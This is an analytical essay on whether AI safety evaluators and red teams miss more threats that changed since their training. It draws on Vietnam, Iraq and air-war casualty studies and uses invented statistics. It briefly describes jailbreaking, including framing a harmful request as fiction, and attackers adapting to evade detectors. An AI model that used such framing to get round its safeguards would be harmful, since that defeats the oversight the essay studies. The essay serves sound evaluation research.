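# Do safety evaluators and red teams perform worst against threats that have changed since their training?

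## The question and how it could be tested

AI companies, government institutes and specialist firms employ people to test whether AI systems are dangerous. Suppose one of them trains a new team on last year's attacks on AI models, and the team starts work today. Some of those attacks no longer work, and attackers have since invented others. The claim is that such a team performs worst when it starts, against the attacks that have changed since its training. The idea comes from war. Armies have had higher casualties early in a combat deployment, and one explanation is that the enemy had changed since the troops trained.

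The team in this example has two handicaps that are easy to confuse. It is inexperienced, which can raise errors even when the threat hasn't changed. Its training is also outdated because it learned on threats that differ from the ones it now faces, and this can raise errors even among veterans. Supervised practice helps beginners, but veterans with outdated training need new material.

### What evaluators do, and how they go wrong

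An evaluator is any person, team, program or test that checks whether an AI system is dangerous or whether someone is misusing it. The threat is whatever the evaluator has to catch. It may be an attack on the model, such as a user trying to extract instructions for a weapon, or a dangerous action by the model, such as breaking into a computer.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, sort current practice into static benchmarks, human raters who judge a model's outputs, and red teams. A static benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks that stays the same after publication, so anybody can run it on any model and compare the scores.

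A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The attackers may be people or programs. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a post from a research centre at Georgetown University, the term began in military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and AI testers took it from cybersecurity. In a typical exercise, the testers learn what the model must not do and then try one prompt after another to make it do that. Much of this work is jailbreaking, which means writing inputs that make a model give help it has been trained to refuse for safety reasons, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a key advantage of red teams over benchmarks is that they can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing.

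A detector, often called a guardrail, is a program that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Its errors are the easiest to count. Its miss rate is the share of threats it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a detector checks 100 attacks and 900 harmless messages, and it misses 20 of the attacks and flags 45 of the harmless messages, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

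Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every message has a miss rate of zero but is useless. In *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on human attention, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain why a fall in detections is ambiguous. The observer may have become worse at telling a signal from noise, which raises both misses and false alarms. Or the observer may have begun to require stronger evidence before raising the alarm, which increases misses but reduces false alarms. An evaluator facing a changed threat could show either pattern, but only the first would mean that its skill had declined. Misses still deserve more attention in safety work. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in studies of how far a model helps people do harm, overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

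Red teams are harder to score because nobody knows how many weaknesses a model has. CSET notes that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Measuring a red team's miss rate therefore requires either flaws known in advance, such as ones the organisers planted, or a long wait to see what others find.

### What counts as a changed threat

Drift is change over time in the inputs or threats that a detector or test encounters. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define it as a difference between two times in p_t(X, y), the joint probability distribution of inputs X and their correct labels y at time t.

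This broad definition covers quite different events. Attackers may start writing in a language that was rare in the detector's training data, which changes the inputs but not how harmful a request is. Or a harmless word may become slang for an illegal drug, so that the same sentence now needs a different label. Software can detect the unfamiliar language without any correct labels, but the new meaning is usually discovered only after somebody has labelled recent examples.

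*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, makes a distinction that matters more for evaluators, between a change in how often known behaviours occur and a change in the behaviours themselves. Suppose an evaluator misses 2% of simple attacks and 30% of elaborate ones. If the share of elaborate attacks rises from a tenth to a half, its overall miss rate climbs from 4.8% to 16%, even though it handles each kind as well as before. Its training covered both kinds, so it would be hard to call that training outdated. A fair test of the claim needs attacks of a kind that the training did not contain.

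Threats may drift for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, such as when a new model has new abilities. But an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so the evaluator's success causes drift. Attackers stop using the attacks that the evaluator catches and make more use of those it misses.

### Two readings of the claim

On the weak reading, any evaluator, whether a veteran, a beginner or a program, does worse on changed threats than on familiar ones. On the strong reading, new evaluators do worst of all on changed threats, and by more than the separate effects of inexperience and change added together.

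Testing both readings requires separate results for new and experienced evaluators on both familiar and changed threats. The miss rates below are invented.

| Miss rate (invented) | Familiar threats | Changed threats | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New evaluators | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Experienced evaluators | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Gap between them | 5 points | 20 points | 15 points |

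The weak reading holds in this example, since both groups miss more of the changed threats. For the strong reading, the baseline is the 5% of familiar threats that experienced evaluators miss. Inexperience alone adds 5 points to that, and change alone adds 15. If the two effects only added up, new evaluators would miss 25% of changed threats. They miss 40%, so the extra effect of combining them is 15 points.

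Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) give its formula for trials of two treatments at once as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. Here p11 is the rate when new evaluators face changed threats, p10 the rate with new evaluators only, p01 the rate with changed threats only, and p00 the rate with neither. With the invented figures, the interaction is 40 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 15.

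If the figure were 25% instead of 40%, the weak reading would hold and the strong one would fail. Experience might even hurt performance. If veterans had learned from years of old attacks to look in the wrong places, they might miss 30% of changed threats while beginners missed 20%, and the formula would give −15.

Someone who measures only beginners on today's attacks and veterans on last year's will find a gap of 35 points (40 against 5), but can't tell how much of it comes from inexperience, from change in the attacks, or from the extra effect.

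The extra effect in the example disappears when measured as a ratio, because new evaluators miss twice as many threats as experienced ones in both columns. Walter and Belo's measure for ratios, (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01), comes to (40 × 5) / (10 × 20) = 1, which means no interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will differ across levels of the other on at least one of the two scales. A researcher therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results, since choosing it afterward would always make it possible to report some interaction.

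For safety work, percentage points seem the better choice because they reflect how many more attacks get through. The invented beginners miss 400 of 1,000 changed attacks and the veterans miss 200; for 1,000 familiar attacks, the numbers are 100 and 50. The gap between the groups is therefore 15 points wider for changed attacks. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, likewise reports general agreement that absolute differences suit public-health purposes when the outcome is a yes or a no. But a 15-point effect would not prove that change affects beginners in some special way, because beginners who miss twice as many attacks of every kind as veterans would produce the same figures. The epidemiologists' reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* includes a similar warning that neither scale points to a particular biological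 mechanism.

Testing the strong reading also takes far more data than testing the weak one. Walter and Belo observe that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions. In the invented example, with 100 attacks in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error around the 15-point effect is about 14 points either way. An effect of 5 points would need roughly nine times as many attacks for the same relative precision. These calculations understate the data needed because they treat every judgement as independent, and a hundred judgements from one evaluator provide less information than one judgement each from a hundred people.

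The changed threats must be equally new to both groups. If the veterans have already met this month's attacks at work, part of their advantage comes from fresher knowledge, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of practice. "Experienced" also has no obvious meaning for a program, because detectors don't practise between updates and fixed tests don't practise at all. Programs can supply good evidence on the weak reading, but the strong reading is mainly about people and teams.

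### What each cause predicts over time

If inexperience is the cause, errors should decrease with practice from the evaluator's first day, even if attackers never change their methods. If outdated training is the cause, errors should increase with the time since the newest example in the training material, until someone updates the training.

The growth need not be smooth. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud, where new tactics may appear overnight after a policy change or develop slowly over months. An evaluator might therefore seem reliable for six months and then fail within a day. Old patterns can also return, making training that seemed obsolete useful again.

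On its first morning, the team in the opening example has no practice and its training is up to a year old, and both matter. As it works, it learns from current attacks, so it gains practice and newer training at the same time. A falling error rate over the first months could therefore come from practice, newer training or both. A fall in casualties during a deployment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

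Other observations can separate outdated training from inexperience. An organisation could train a second team of beginners on this month's attacks and have it work alongside the first. If inexperience alone explains the misses, both teams will start equally badly. When an unfamiliar kind of attack appears in the middle of veterans' careers, outdated training should cause a sudden rise in their misses, and inexperience should not. A detector that nobody retrains gives a third comparison, because practice cannot affect it. Researchers should evaluate detectors in time order, training them only on earlier data and testing them only on later data. If they shuffle the dates instead, examples of later attacks leak into the training set and hide any drop in performance on new attacks.

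### What else could produce the same pattern

An obvious rival explanation is that some testers get harder cases than others. If managers give newcomers the cases that nobody else wants, newcomers will miss more, whatever their skill. If managers give veterans the newest and strangest attacks, this may hide a real advantage of experience. Bengio and colleagues point out that the make-up of a red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results. A team may also find less this year than last because it had less time to look. Some testers of new models report having days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

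Counts of missed attacks are misleading when evaluators face different numbers of attacks. An evaluator who misses 100 attacks out of 2,000 has the same miss rate as one who misses 50 out of 1,000, but looks twice as bad if only the misses are counted. Counts would also make newcomers on the busiest shift seem to miss attacks because of inexperience, and a surge in attacks would make everyone's training seem to have become less effective.

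Evaluators can appear to improve with experience when the weaker ones have simply left. Suppose a firm hires ten evaluators, of whom five miss 5% of attacks and five miss 15%, for an average of 10%. If the weaker five leave within the year, the average falls to 5%. This is the same gap as between beginners and veterans in the invented table, though no one has improved. Researchers could detect this by following the same individuals from their first day, but not by comparing this year's recruits with long-serving staff.

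Carelessness can look like either cause. Beginners may skip steps because they do not yet know which ones matter, and veterans may skip them because nothing has gone wrong for years. Even within a single shift, people tend to detect fewer rare targets the longer they watch for them, a pattern called the vigilance decrement, which Skinner and Giesbrecht discuss. A rise in misses over an afternoon has nothing to do with how old anyone's training is. A supervisor could check for carelessness by slipping a few familiar attacks into the day's work. A careless evaluator will miss some of those too, while an attentive one with outdated training should still catch them.

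## Early casualties in ground units in Vietnam and Iraq

During the Vietnam War, Pentagon analysts tested a version of the idea that casualties run higher early on, and the US Army revisited it in Iraq about forty years later.

### New commanders in Vietnam

In January 1968, analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office published an article asking whether American units in Vietnam lost fewer men as their commanders gained experience. The question mattered because the Army replaced its commanders quickly. Of 118 battalion commanders whose tours ended normally, 69 left before completing six months. Of 243 company commanders, 123 left before completing four months. In peacetime, the Army required battalion commanders to serve at least 18 months and company commanders at least a year.

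The analysts studied casualty data from 1965 and 1966 for the Army's manoeuvre battalions, the units that go out and fight, and their roughly 100 rifle companies. For each group of commanders, they divided the battle deaths in the commanders' units by the months spent in command, treating early and later months separately. A battalion that lost 12 men in four months under one commander would have a rate of three deaths per month of command.

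The analysts also counted deaths in "sizeable skirmishes" separately. A day qualified if a single company lost at least five men, and the count then included any deaths that day in the battalion's other rifle companies. They thought the battalion commander had more influence over these deaths than over the rest, because he chose which companies to send into a fight and where, often from a helicopter overhead, whereas snipers, mines and booby traps caused most of the smaller losses.

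The rates below are battle deaths per month of command. "Early" means the first six months for battalion commanders and the first four for company commanders.

| Group and type of death | Early months | Later months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All battalion commanders, sizeable skirmishes | 2.46 | 1.62 |
| 26 long-serving battalion commanders, sizeable skirmishes | 2.39 | 1.19 |
| The same 26, other battle deaths | 2.78 | 2.33 |
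| The same 26, all battle deaths | 5.17 | 3.51 |
| Company commanders, sizeable skirmishes | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Company commanders, all battle deaths | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

Battalions lost about a third fewer men in sizeable skirmishes once their commander had served six months. To check whether this was only because the Army had removed weaker commanders early, the analysts followed 26 commanders who stayed past six months and compared each man's later months with his own earlier ones. The rate at which they lost men in sizeable skirmishes halved. In their first six months, these commanders had lost soldiers at the same rate as those who left sooner, so they don't seem to have been better from the start.

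Other deaths fell much less, by about a sixth. The analysts said losses to snipers, mines and booby traps were as high under experienced battalion commanders as under new ones. So what the commanders learned seems to have helped mainly in large firefights.

The improvement was smaller for company commanders, and the analysts doubted that the company commanders' own experience explained it. New battalion commanders tended to replace their company commanders, so many new company commanders would have been serving under a new battalion commander, whose inexperience might account for the extra deaths.

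The analysts also calculated a company commander's own risk of being killed or seriously wounded in each month of his command. The risk rose in each of the first four months, to about 7.6% in the fourth, then dropped in the fifth to about a third of that and stayed low. If inexperience were the main danger, one would expect the risk to start high and then fall. The analysts concluded that a captain who had survived four months could stay for another six at less additional risk than he had already faced.

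It's hard to say why the risk climbed for four months instead of being highest when the men were newest. New captains may have kept back at first and taken more chances as they grew confident. The boldest may have been hit by the fourth month, leaving the more careful ones in command. The peak may also be partly luck, since with 243 tours it probably rests on about a dozen casualties.

### The Army's objections

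In comments on a draft of the article, the Army's operations staff in Washington agreed that casualties and time in command were correlated but disputed what the correlation meant.

The staff first objected that units had different jobs. A battalion guarding farmers during a two-week rice harvest will lose fewer men than one attacking fortified North Vietnamese positions near the border, whoever is in command. The staff added that a count of American deaths ignores what the unit achieved. It cited the 1st Cavalry Division's battle in the Ia Drang Valley in 1965, where none of the battalion commanders had been in combat for more than three months. The Army judged the battle a major victory, but the analysts' measure would count it as a poor performance because losses were heavy.

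The analysts replied that they would have liked to include missions, the intensity of the fighting and enemy losses, but had no such data. They assumed that differences in these factors would even out because their figures covered many units and areas over a long period. But the differences would even out only if they were unrelated to how long the commander had served, and the staff's second objection gave a reason to think they were related.

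No American army unit had completed six months in Vietnam before the last two months of 1965, and only three battalions had done so by the end of that year. Nearly all of the "later months" in the data must therefore come from 1966, while the "early months" come from both years. In 1965, everyone from the privates to the battalion commander's superiors was new to the war, so a new commander with a new battalion can't be compared fairly with an experienced commander whose men have also had six months of combat.

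This was the objection the analysts could test, so they reran the comparison on 1966 alone. New battalion commanders still lost more men in sizeable skirmishes than experienced ones, and the analysts said their conclusions stood. But the new commanders' rate fell from 2.46 to about 2.2 deaths a month, so including the 1965 data had made them look somewhat worse than they were. The Ia Drang battle probably explains part of this, because all of its deaths occurred under commanders in their early months of command.

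The rerun only partly addresses the objection. American battalions kept arriving in 1966, and in a newly arrived battalion the commander and his men were both new. To separate the effect of his inexperience from that of theirs, the analysts would have had to compare new commanders who took over experienced battalions with new commanders who arrived with inexperienced ones, and they didn't report that comparison.

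The third objection was that commanders "burn out". The staff wrote that after some months of hard fighting, a commander becomes too cautious and reluctant to take calculated risks, perhaps without noticing it, and that his unit then loses fewer men because it is fighting less. The analysts could find no data showing that long-serving commanders became less effective, though they accepted that this didn't disprove the objection. They suspected that the Army rotated its commanders mainly to give more officers combat experience.

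This is the most serious of the three objections, because either caution or skill would produce the fall in the table. Counting fights as well as deaths would help distinguish them. A battalion whose commander has become more cautious should get into fewer large fights but lose about as many men in each, while one whose commander has become more skilful should lose fewer men per fight against a similar enemy. The published rates combine the number of fights with the losses in each, so we can't tell from them whether caution or skill caused the fall.

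### The reply from Saigon

MACV, the American military command in Vietnam, sent comments after the article appeared. It considered it a truism that experience in battle reduces losses. For example, it said, the enemy's attacks followed patterns of timing and method that a unit could learn by encountering them. But MACV doubted the size of the effect.

It mainly objected that the analysts had assumed battles were equally intense and frequent in the early and later months of command. It also asked how many skirmishes each rate was based on and how the losses were spread among them. The analysts had no data on intensity and repeated that the differences should average out.

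MACV was right to ask, because the later months contain very little fighting. The data include 434 months of command by battalion commanders in their first six months and only 50 by commanders past that point. Sizeable skirmishes killed 81 men in those 50 months, and each killed at least five, so there were at most 16 of them. The 26 long-serving commanders had 51 such deaths in 43 months, which means at most ten skirmishes. Even these commanders had served only about seven and a half months on average.

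If a typical sizeable skirmish killed ten men, the 81 deaths would amount to about eight skirmishes, whereas about twelve would be expected in 50 months at the new commanders' rate. If skirmishes happened at random and experience made no difference, there would still be eight or fewer about one time in seven. The real skirmishes may have been smaller and more numerous, which would strengthen the result. But the analysts' figures are much weaker evidence than a count of more than a thousand deaths would suggest.

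MACV also gave the same figures as percentages. Commanders in their first six months accounted for about 90% of the time in command, and their units suffered about 93% of the deaths in sizeable skirmishes. The difference looks much smaller this way than as 2.46 against 1.62, because experienced commanders accounted for so little of the total time. If the 434 months under newer commanders had been as safe as the later months, about 365 fewer men would have died. That is a large effect, if it was real and experience caused it.

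Finally, MACV found that the tables disagreed. It calculated from the table of tour lengths that commanders had spent a total of about 588 months in their first half-year of command, while the table of deaths listed 434. The analysts explained that the tour lengths included some commanders from 1967, while the deaths covered only 1965 and 1966. They agreed that more data would help but doubted that it would change their conclusions.

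Battalions probably lost fewer men after their commander's sixth month. The study's best evidence is its comparison of 26 commanders with their own earlier records, which rules out the simplest explanation, that only good commanders stayed. The drop could still be due to burnout, the troops' growing experience or a change in the war between 1965 and 1966.

### The first 100 days in Iraq

The Iraq evidence comes from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects and shares soldiers' experience. In 2007 it began publishing handbooks on surviving the first 100 days of a deployment. *New Handbook Helps Soldiers Survive First 100 Days in Iraq* (Prince, 2007) reports that the Center wrote the first handbook because casualty rates had been higher in the first 100 days.

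It is unclear how much higher early casualties are. *New Army Handbooks Focus on First 100 Days of Combat* (Selby, 2008) reports that the Center's director, Colonel Steven Mains, and one of its analysts, Milton Hileman, described a "small but clear rise" in casualties early in a deployment. Mains said this was nothing new, and air forces have said much the same about a pilot's first ten missions. *Center Brings Lessons from Field to Soldiers* (Lopez, 2008) also quotes Mains describing a "small rise", after which the numbers were "pretty stable". But in *The Center for Lessons Learned*, from the radio programme This American Life, Mains said statistical analysis had shown that "most of the casualties happen in the first 100 days".

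These two descriptions are difficult to reconcile. The first 100 days make up 27% of a 12-month deployment, so for more than half of the casualties to happen in them, the daily rate would have to be over two and a half times as high as it was afterwards, which is not a small rise. In a 15-month deployment, which the Army also used in Iraq, it would have to be about three and a half times as high. The two descriptions would be consistent for a tour of about seven months, but that was the usual length for the Marine Corps, not the Army.

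None of these accounts includes the number of casualties, the size of the rise or the units the Center examined, and the Center does not appear to have published its analysis. The "small rise" is the safer description because it is the more modest claim and Mains used it in two separate accounts in 2008. But without the figures, nobody outside the Center can check whether the rise was larger than chance would produce or whether the early months of deployments happened to coincide with heavy fighting.

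*Death and Injury Rates of U.S. Military Personnel in Iraq* (Goldberg, 2010) gives casualty rates per person-year, meaning one soldier spending one year in the country. Before the "surge" of extra troops began in early 2007, the enemy wounded 3,166 American troops per 100,000 person-years. During the surge the rate was 2,409, about a quarter lower. These figures compare periods of the war and count new arrivals together with experienced troops, so they don't show whether new arrivals were wounded more often.

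Changes in the war could easily be mistaken for an effect of troops being new. Goldberg found that the rate of troops wounded in action rose in the first few months of the surge and later fell below its earlier level. A brigade that arrived at the start of the surge could have seen its casualties rise and then fall even if its soldiers had learned nothing. To isolate the effect of arrival, the Center would have had to compare new and established units in the same area during the same weeks.

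### What the soldiers said

The Center questioned about 1,700 soldiers to find out what they learn during a deployment. Mains wanted to know what a soldier understands on day 250 that he needed to know during the first 100 days. Prince writes that about 1,000 of the answers came from interviews with units in Kuwait that were leaving the war and with soldiers at three bases in the United States. The rest came from a 23-question survey on the Center's website.

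The soldiers mostly talked about complacency. They told Hileman that it had contributed in some way to every casualty they saw, according to Selby's report, carried by the American Forces Press Service. By this they meant things like leaving the base without all their equipment, ignoring standard procedures and failing to inspect a patrol before it went out. This American Life also mentions patrolling at the same time each day or along the same route, which lets an enemy prepare an ambush.

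Complacency may well have killed soldiers, but it doesn't easily explain why casualties come early. Mains told Lopez that soldiers go several days without an incident, expect the peace to continue and stop checking their weapons before each patrol. That kind of carelessness should grow over a deployment and make the later months more dangerous. It could explain an early peak only if soldiers arrived careless and the first casualties made them more careful, or if the same lapses did more harm to new soldiers.

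Survivors are also more likely to remember a skipped inspection if a friend died after it than if everyone came home. To show that complacency raised the risk, the Center would have needed to know how common such lapses were on patrols without casualties. The interviews are better evidence of what soldiers thought was worth teaching than of what caused the casualties.

Another of Mains's explanations fits an early peak much better. He told Lopez that a unit needs time to learn the subtle signals of a place, such as a street with suddenly fewer people on it because residents know something is about to happen. A newcomer would miss this signal even if the insurgents had used the same methods for years. Soldiers normally pick up this local knowledge by being there, and Mains hoped to pass it on in print before they left home.

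The Center's account does mention a changed enemy, but as a warning. Hileman told This American Life that the enemy was sophisticated, watched what American soldiers did and learned from it. About half of the 79-page handbook dealt with improvised bombs, with photographs of detonators made from household objects such as a car's key remote. Such an enemy can make training outdated. But the enemy would keep adapting after the hundredth day, when by Mains's account casualties had levelled off. Adaptation alone could explain the early peak only if the enemy changed a great deal between a unit's training and its arrival, and after that no faster than the unit could learn. That's possible, but the Center published nothing that would test it.

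More than 70% of the soldiers said their unit had been trained and ready to go, the American Forces Press Service reported. This is weak evidence against the idea that outdated training caused the early casualties. The question was about readiness in general, and a unit may have trained well for most of its work and still have met one kind of bomb that its instructors had never seen. Soldiers' opinions of their training are also a poor substitute for a record of what it contained and which attacks later hurt them.

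The handbooks could have provided a better test. The Army printed more than 200,000 copies of the soldiers' edition. If missing knowledge caused the early casualties, units that received good, recent advice should have had a smaller rise in casualties in their first 100 days than units that deployed without it. None of the accounts includes this comparison. Comparing casualties before and after 2007 wouldn't answer the question, because the surge and the later fall in casualties came at about the same time.

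### Time in the post and change in the enemy

In both cases the Army measured time in command or time in the country. Neither set of data separates the kinds of attack that troops had trained for from the kinds they hadn't. Showing that newcomers suffer most from changed threats would require comparing them with more experienced soldiers against both kinds of attack.

The evidence from the Vietnam study somewhat favors inexperience as the cause. When a battalion changes commanders in the middle of its tour, it faces the same enemy the day after as the day before. If deaths tend to be higher under the new commander, his inexperience in the job is a more natural explanation than a change in the enemy. Many of these commanders weren't new to Vietnam either, since the analysts found that officers were as likely to take command late in their tour of duty as early in it.

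Comparing those officers could separate the effect of inexperience from that of outdated training. Officers who took over a battalion in their first week in Vietnam were as new to the post as those who had first spent several months on a staff there, but they knew only what they had learned before arriving, while the staff officers had recent knowledge of the enemy. If outdated training caused deaths, the newly arrived officers' battalions should have lost more men. The analysts used the dates to check whether training in Vietnam explained the short command tours, but did not report battle deaths for the two groups.

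In Iraq, whole units arrived together, and Mains pointed out that the junior leaders were as new to the theatre as their soldiers. This would have made a comparison like the one in Vietnam harder. But by 2007 many soldiers were in Iraq for a second time. They had already been in combat, though their knowledge of the insurgents' methods might have been a year or two old. If these soldiers had shown the same early rise in casualties as first-timers, lack of combat practice could hardly have been the main cause, and outdated knowledge or an unfamiliar district would have been more likely. If they had shown no early rise, inexperience would have been the better explanation. The Center's public accounts don't separate the two groups.

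## Fighter pilots and Ukrainian recruits trained for a different enemy

The American fighter crews who flew over North Vietnam had trained against aircraft like their own, but the enemy aircraft they met were smaller and turned more tightly.

### The air war over North Vietnam

The main American fighter was the F-4 Phantom, a fast two-seater designed to intercept attackers rather than to dogfight. The North Vietnamese flew Soviet-built MiGs. According to *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), American crews shot down 118 MiGs from 1965 to 1968 and lost 55 aircraft, an exchange ratio of 2.1 to 1. In the Korean War, the Air Force's ratio had been 4.7 to 1 in the first two years and 13.9 to 1 in the last.

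Other accounts give different figures. Halldale's *Patron Saint of the ‘Flags’*, a profile of the officer who devised Red Flag, puts the ratio at 10 to 1 in Korea and at best 2 to 1 in Vietnam, more probably 1 to 1. An Air Force table from 1970 lists 900 enemy aircraft and 139 American ones for the whole Korean War, or about 6.5 to 1. The ratio clearly fell, but the size of the drop depends on which Korean figure is right.

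The enemy also changed tactics during the war. In 1967, ground controllers began guiding MiG-21s at low altitude, below American radar coverage. The MiGs got behind an American formation, climbed, and made a single fast pass, often before anybody saw them. From July 1967 to March 1968, the Americans lost 26 aircraft and shot down 24.

Outdated training may not fully explain this, because the crews had also become less experienced. The Air Force had decided that no pilot should have to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one. Angevine reports that its fighter pilots averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft in 1965, while those facing MiGs in June 1968 had just 240. The least experienced pilots therefore met the newest tactics, and we can't tell from the exchange ratio whether the inexperience or the new tactics mattered more.

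The weapons were part of the problem, so even a perfectly trained pilot would have shot down fewer MiGs than expected. Operational tests before the war had predicted a 71% hit rate for the Sparrow missile, but only about 27 of the 330 fired between 1965 and 1968 brought down an aircraft, or 8%. The testers had fired almost all their missiles at drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, and had blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

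### Project Red Baron

In 1966, a Pentagon research office asked for a study of these air fights. The study became known as Project Red Baron, and Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967) was the first of its four planned volumes. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, a summary in a magazine of the Air Force's training command, lists three findings. Crews had to prepare for so many kinds of mission that they seldom mastered air combat. Those who were shot down rarely saw the attacker. Before combat, few crews had any experience against the equipment and tactics of the enemy's smaller, more manoeuvrable fighters.

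The training programme shows the size of the mismatch between training and the enemy described in the third finding. Angevine writes that from 1954 to 1962, a standard six months of Air Force fighter training included more than 100 missions against ground targets and six against other aircraft. To prevent accidents, commanders limited how hard pilots could manoeuvre and had them practise only against similar aircraft.

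This could cause specific errors. *Prepare the Fighter Force*, a thesis by an Air Force major (Rusing, 1980), quotes an officer who told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that crews had failed to spot the smaller MiGs and had misjudged their range. A pilot who judges distance by how big a Phantom looks will think a MiG is farther away than it is. More hours against Phantoms wouldn't correct this and might strengthen the habit.

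But the finding doesn't show how many aircraft were lost because of the mismatch. Measuring that would require comparing crews who had practised against small fighters with crews who hadn't, and few crews had that practice. A MiG that attacks unseen from behind may also kill a pilot who has trained against MiGs for years.

### What happened when the Navy changed its training

The Navy accidentally ran something close to that comparison. In 1968 Captain Frank Ault investigated the Navy's poor results and recommended better training in air combat. Late that year the Navy set up the school known as Top Gun, where experienced combat pilots taught crews to fight aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. More than 200 naval aviators had been through it by mid-1972. The Air Force considered changing its training but decided it couldn't spare the time or the aircraft.

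The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 and resumed in 1972. In the 13 months before the pause, the Navy had shot down nine MiGs and lost six aircraft. From January 1972 to January 1973, its Phantom squadrons shot down 24 and lost two, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 in the same period and lost 24, or 2 to 1.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two services had been equally likely to lose any given fight, the chance of the Navy having two or fewer of the 26 losses would have been less than 1%. Other differences between the services are more plausible explanations. The Navy's latest Sidewinder missile scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's scored four in 31 attempts. The Navy also had good radar on ships off the coast to warn its pilots, and it sent experienced men back on repeated cruises. Warning alone seems to have helped a lot, because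 the Air Force's ratio rose to almost 4 to 1 after it opened its own warning centre in July 1972.

Angevine concludes, partly from testimony, that training was the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war gave the Navy's training as the main reason for its success, and naval aviators said their MiG encounters were like Top Gun against weaker opponents. I am less sure, because the two services also differed in many other ways, but this is still the best evidence from the air war that training against the right enemy matters.

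### The claim about ten missions

The Air Force's later reforms also rested on a claim, which sources state differently, that pilots were most at risk in their first missions. Rusing quotes a statement that most losses in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam occurred in a pilot's first eight to ten missions. Leading Edge Airpower's *Red Flag, Realistic Training, and the U.S. Air Force’s Way of War* (2015) says pilots in Vietnam survived at an "exponentially better" rate after ten missions.

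The share of losses that fall in a pilot's first ten missions depends on how many missions pilots fly, as well as on how dangerous each mission is. If pilots fly only 15 missions each, most losses will fall in the first ten even when every mission is equally dangerous. But if most losses fall in the first ten missions of a 100-mission tour that nearly everyone survives, the early missions were roughly nine times as dangerous as the later ones.

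The claim is hard to trace to any data. Rusing gives no counts of pilots or losses. Angevine writes that officers who promoted Red Flag in 1975 knew of such research, but he cites only works from 1990 and 2008. Halldale credits "other studies" rather than Red Baron.

Air Force analysts Millikam and Frick searched the records of three wars for signs that pilots improved with combat, and judged the evidence inconclusive in *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (1970). For Vietnam, the results of individual fights were known, but Red Baron had not published how many earlier encounters each pilot had had. Later Red Baron volumes may have included those counts, though neither Rusing nor Angevine cites them for the claim. The ten-mission rule for Vietnam seems to exist only in retellings.

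The nearest thing to a primary source covers other wars and doesn't count missions. Weiss (1966), in *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War*, studied Richthofen's fighter wing and American pilots flying with the French in the First World War, and a German fighter wing in the Second. He counted "decisive combats", in which a pilot either was killed or shot somebody down. His estimate of the risk in a pilot's jth decisive combat was

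p_j = K_(j−1) / (S_j + K_(j−1)),

where K_(j−1) is the number of pilots killed in air combat with j−1 victories and S_j is the number who went on to score at least j. If 40 pilots died without a victory and 60 won at least one, the risk in the first decisive combat was 40%.

Weiss found that the risk fell about twentyfold over the first five decisive combats and was around 2% between the tenth and the thirtieth. These figures don't show where the ten-mission rule came from, because they count decisive combats rather than missions. A pilot who has survived ten decisive combats has shot down ten aircraft, which most pilots never do. He may have flown hundreds of missions, since fights in which neither side lost anyone don't count.

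### Why survivors look as if they have learned

Weiss doubted that learning explained the fall and thought it more likely that the weak pilots had died early. Suppose, for example, that 100 pilots start a tour, half with a 2% risk of being shot down on each mission and half with a 10% risk. None of them improves with experience, and those who are shot down do not return.

| Missions survived | Pilots at 2% risk | Pilots at 10% risk | Average risk on next mission |
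| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 10 | about 41 | about 17 | 4.4% |
| 20 | about 33 | about 6 | 3.2% |

The average risk falls by more than a quarter after ten missions because more of the weaker pilots have been lost. About 42 pilots are lost in the first ten missions and 19 in the next ten. This drop in losses is also misleading, because losses would fall even if all the pilots were identical. If every pilot faced a constant 6% risk per mission, 46 would be lost in the first ten missions and 25 in the next ten, because fewer pilots would remain.

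Weiss's figures fall much more steeply than this. To explain the drop without pilots learning, he had to suppose that few pilots were average and most were either very likely to survive a decisive combat or very likely to die in it. Millikam and Frick pointed out that this odd distribution doesn't support his view, because he derived it by assuming that skill never changes. They suspected that both learning and the loss of weaker pilots contributed.

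The Korean data have the same problem. The American exchange ratio improved greatly towards the end of that war, which could mean that pilots learned, that weaker pilots were no longer flying, or that the enemy's pilots got worse. The Vietnam command study could compare commanders with their own earlier records. That comparison isn't possible for pilots who were killed, because they have no later record. Millikam and Frick therefore proposed experiments in simulators, where pilots who lose can be tested again.

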